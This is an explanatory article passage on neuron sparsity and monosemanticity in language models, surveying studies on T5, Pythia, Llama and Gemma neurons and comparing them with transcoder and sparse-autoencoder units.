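Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted active neurons in T5-Base, an older Google language model with 3,072 ReLU neurons in each of its 24 MLP layers. Before training, about half of the neurons were active on a typical token, because random weights produce positive and negative inputs equally often. After training, only 2.7% were active on average, or about 83 neurons per layer, even though nothing in the training loss encouraged sparsity. Individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12%.

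Only a small share of T5's neurons fire on each token, and most individual neurons fire rarely. Li and colleagues also measured how often each neuron fired over about 410,000 tokens, because an average can hide large differences between neurons. In the first layer, 93.5% of neurons fired on fewer than one token in ten, although a few fired on about half of the tokens. Every neuron in that layer fired at least once, and the other layers showed a similar pattern.

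The team also tested whether the sparsity comes from structure in the data. They trained an image model on photographs with random labels, and in every layer fewer than 10% of neurons were active. Sparsity also appeared when they replaced the photographs with random pixels. They suspect that the training process causes the sparsity, because in a simplified model the first training steps push activations down. Since a network can become sparse even when its labels have nothing to do with its inputs, a low firing rate is weak evidence that a neuron has a clear meaning.

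Li and colleagues didn't examine what T5's neurons respond to. T5 is also much less sparse than some later models. Its neurons fire, on average, nearly 30 times as often as those in Korznikov and colleagues' main model. Most newer models use gated MLPs with smooth activation functions. Their activations are rarely exactly zero, so counting the nonzero ones no longer measures sparsity well.

### One neuron for French, three for "social security"

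*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) directly examined what neurons mean in seven Pythia models, an older family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia uses GELU, so its inactive neurons have outputs close to zero instead of exactly zero. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 features, such as "this text is in French", from the activations of at most k neurons. If a classifier with k = 1 succeeds, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature in the test data.

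Some neurons appeared to be monosemantic. One neuron was active on French text and another on code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron responded to the word "return", which many programming languages use, only when the surrounding code was in Go. Fixing a French neuron at zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. Doing the same in the largest model raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

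Gurnee and colleagues warn that they can't prove each of these neurons has only one meaning. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, which could count as part of the same feature. A second meaning might be so rare that random samples of text never include it.

The team got a very different result when it looked for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", without firing on either word alone. Many neurons seemed almost perfect in this test, but in a wider sample of text, they responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For one neuron that fires on "prime factors", 16 of the 20 strongest activations across 10 billion tokens were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 would miss nearly everything else the neuron does.

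A model can still recognize a phrase by combining polysemantic neurons. In one layer, three such neurons all responded to "social security", and the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens. For example, if three neurons each have an activation of 3 for "social security" and 5 for a different other phrase, the sum is 9 for "social security" and 5 for each of the other phrases.

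Two-token phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because only one can end at any given token, so no two occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that features in their toy networks could share neurons with the least interference under this condition.

These neurons are concentrated in the early layers, where neurons also tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, negative biases were associated with monosemantic neurons. In Pythia, strongly negative biases probably help keep a neuron from firing on partial matches, such as "social" without "security", but they don't limit the neuron to one phrase.

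A neuron can therefore fire rarely without having a single meaning. One that responds to a thousand different phrases, each found once in a million tokens, would fire about as rarely as the average neuron in Korznikov and colleagues' main model.

### Small circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers may be able to trace how a model makes a particular prediction even if its neurons are polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder units.

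The main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does" instead of "do". The team estimated how much each neuron affected the model's preference between the two verbs, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and removing those 200 nearly eliminated it.

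Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they treated each entry of the MLP layer's output as a neuron. W₂ has already mixed the neurons' activations in that output, which has no privileged basis. Using the activations from before W₂ made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Autoencoder circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits when Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect with the usual method, integrated gradients. The gap closed only when they switched to RelP. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between two activation values, while RelP holds certain nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the current input and needs only one gradient calculation. Results were broadly similar in the two Gemma 2 models they tested.

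They also traced how a version of Llama trained for chat answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons for this question, picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. In more than half of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model prefer the state over its capital.

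As with the Sparse Transformer, a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has one meaning. The comparison with autoencoders also depends on how researchers judge circuits. Using a different score on Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that Google's Gemma Scope transcoders explained predictions better than the same number of neurons, but their own TopK transcoders did not.

### Two detectors in one gated neuron

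Shabalin and Piotrowski studied individual neurons in more detail. They count each gated neuron as two units because its positive and negative activations usually respond to different inputs. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, and its activation is

a = σ(g) · u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

Here x is the layer's input. σ(g) is close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is strongly positive. A strong activation therefore usually needs a large positive g and a large u of either sign. For example, if g is 4, the activation is about 16 when u is 4 and about −16 when u is −4.

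The neuron is most sensitive to changes in the direction w_up + w_gate in the first case and w_up − w_gate in the second. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so text that produces strong positive activations may have nothing in common with text that produces strong negative ones. Someone who examined both signs together could call the neuron polysemantic even if each sign had a clear meaning.

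Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units turns the 10,240 neurons in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B into 20,480 units without changing the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski then kept only the strongest activations on each token, usually 32, 64 or 128 of them, and treated the rest as zero.

### Sorting passages by neuron

To test whether the units had recognizable meanings, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another. The model then had to decide which of the two units a new passage activated. Guessing would be right half the time. Each comparison used 500 trials.

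This is the test in which neurons matched transcoder units on their strongest activations but did worse over a wider range. The wider range included only activations that remained after the limit on each token, so the test did not cover a neuron's weakest responses.

A neuron with more than one meaning can also pass this test. If half of a neuron's passages are about the color red and half are about transparency, while the other unit responds to apologies, the judge could sort every passage correctly. The test is better at detecting neurons whose activations have no recognizable theme than neurons with two clear themes.

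Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for several meanings within single neurons. From a sample of a million tokens, they took up to 4,096 strong activations of each of 50 random neurons, and grouped each neuron's activations into 16 clusters by which other neurons were active. A larger Claude model could tell two clusters from the same neuron apart about 93% of the time. So a neuron often responds to distinguishable kinds of text even on the 0.4% of tokens where it is most active.

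The clustering method divides any neuron's activations into groups, even those of a neuron with one broad meaning, so the result doesn't mean that 93% of neurons are polysemantic. For example, a neuron that responds to both French recipes and French court rulings might simply detect French, even though the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart.

### How neurons combine to represent "red"

A neuron's strong activations can have clearly different meanings. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one of its middle layers are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", "visible" and "redirect". Another responds to several colors and to the word "color". The third responds to words that look or sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". Red is what the three have in common, though none of them responds only to red.

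One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders had units whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". One such unit's weights were roughly a mixture of the weights of the red-and-transparent neuron and the color neuron, plus small contributions from two other neurons. Here, the transcoder seems to have separated a meaning that the individual neurons combine with other meanings.

The Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer had a unit that copied the red-and-transparent neuron, including both meanings. Such copies are common. In one Gemma Scope transcoder about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the units closely matched the input and output directions of a single neuron, and these units accounted for 64% of the transcoder's activations.

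A typical copy was active about a third as often as the neuron it matched, even when the researchers counted only the neuron's strongest activations. The copy therefore behaved somewhat like the original neuron with a higher threshold. The red-and-transparent copy shows that a higher threshold can leave both meanings in place.

### Two-word phrases

Transcoders' advantage was clearest on phrases, as one would expect from Gurnee and colleagues' results. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "public health". For each phrase, they found the single unit in the first six layers that best distinguished it from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the passage that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase.

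| Model | Units tested | Top passage contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope transcoder | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka transcoder | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Ordinary TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

The 75.6% figure is for one transcoder and isn't typical of them all. The ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen was hardly better than the model's neurons.

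No neuron in Gemma 3 4B had one of the phrases as its strongest meaning, but classifiers that used eight neurons from one layer distinguished the phrases almost perfectly. This shows that, as with the three neurons for "social security" in Pythia, a feature can be easy to detect even when no neuron is devoted to it.

Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has about 90,000 neurons in its routed experts, nearly nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B has per layer. More neurons leave more room for dedicated phrase detectors, and each neuron can act only on the tokens routed to its expert. Either difference could explain the 20.1%, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't separate these causes.

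Transcoders didn't have this advantage on broader features. On 113 other classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and programming languages, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best transcoder unit in all eight models tested. These scores don't show that the neurons were monosemantic, because a neuron can be useful for a task even if it responds mainly to something correlated with the right answer.

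### Ignoring weak activations or training without them

Korznikov and colleagues kept only a layer's strongest activations throughout training, so the rest of their model never received the weaker ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the strongest activations, but they did so in models that had trained without any such limit, so the original model still uses the activations they left out.

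The neuron described earlier fires strongly on academic citations and weakly on unrelated tokens. If researchers apply a threshold that ignores its weak activations, it looks like a pure citation neuron. But the threshold changes only their description of the neuron, not its behaviour, because the original model still adds the neuron's output to the residual stream on the unrelated tokens.

Many weak activations can add up to a substantial part of a layer's output. Suppose that 64 neurons in a layer have an activation of 5 and 10,000 others have an activation of 0.2, and that their value vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. The length of a sum of random vectors grows with the square root of their number. The strong neurons therefore add a vector of length about 5 × 8 = 40, and the weak ones add a vector about half as long, 0.2 × 100 = 20.

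Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how much the weak activations matter by removing them from Gemma 3 4B as it ran. The model's predictions changed greatly, and the layers' outputs were less accurate than if each layer had always produced its average output. This is probably partly because Gemma 3 normalizes each MLP layer's output, which changes the scale of whatever remains.

The results improved when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct each layer's reduced output. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original's than when transcoders replaced its MLP layers, though the transcoders still reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. The corrections can't recover information that only the discarded neurons carried, so the strong activations must contain much of what the predictions depend on. However, the comparison with transcoders favors the neurons, because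 Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections partly to match the original predictions, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce a layer's output.

Training with a limit makes such corrections unnecessary, because the model uses only the activations that researchers see. It doesn't guarantee that a neuron's activations all have one meaning. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, some of the weak activations that remained didn't match their neuron's main meaning.

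### When sparser dictionaries aren't better

Researchers can also vary sparsity in the sparse autoencoders, or dictionaries, they train on a finished model. The first version of *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* reported that sparser autoencoders didn't always separate concepts better. A strict limit on active units could plausibly make separation worse, because when a token has many features, the dictionary may have to leave some out or cover several with one unit.

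Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that more sparsity has benefits and drawbacks. They compared two Gemma Scope transcoders for the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. For each neuron, they used the transcoder's units to divide the neuron's strong activations into groups, and a Claude model tried to tell pairs of groups apart. The last two columns measure the error in the layer's output and the change in the model's predictions, so lower is better.

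| Average number of active units | Groups told apart correctly | Unexplained variance in the output | KL divergence of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 87% | 0.156 | 4.59 |
| 154 | 79% | 0.106 | 1.23 |

The sparser transcoder produced groups that were easier to tell apart, but it was less accurate and changed the model's predictions much more. The researchers had to leave out neurons that produced too few usable groups, so the two accuracy figures may not cover the same neurons.

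What a dictionary learns depends on more than the number of active units. In the phrase test, the two Qwen transcoders were trained similarly, except that the Matryoshka version also had to reconstruct the layer's output using only the first part of its dictionary, with the size of that part varying at random. It found about eight times as many phrases as the ordinary transcoder. Making the ordinary transcoder sparser might not have produced the same improvement.

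### Whether larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons

On average, the larger Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied needed fewer neurons to represent a feature. The change was clearest for programming languages and facts about people, and small for parts of speech and compound words. The smallest models, however, represented some simple features of the text with the fewest neurons. These results don't support, as a general rule, some researchers' claim that monosemantic neurons become rarer as models grow.

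Counting neurons that match a fixed list of features can also be misleading, because larger models may divide a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and emphasis in online posts. The larger model would seem to lack a neuron for capital letters, even though each of its three neurons had a more specific meaning.

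The claim could also refer to the share of monosemantic neurons or to their number. The smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest has about 524,000. If the monosemantic share fell from 10% to 5% between these models, the number of monosemantic neurons would still rise from about 1,200 to 26,000.

In Elhage and colleagues' ratings of ordinary models, about a third of neurons had a clear theme at every size up to 50 billion parameters, with no obvious decline. But the raters looked mainly at strong activations, so neurons could have gained other meanings as models grew without affecting the ratings. A proper test would require researchers to rate random neurons over their full range of activations in models that differ only in size.
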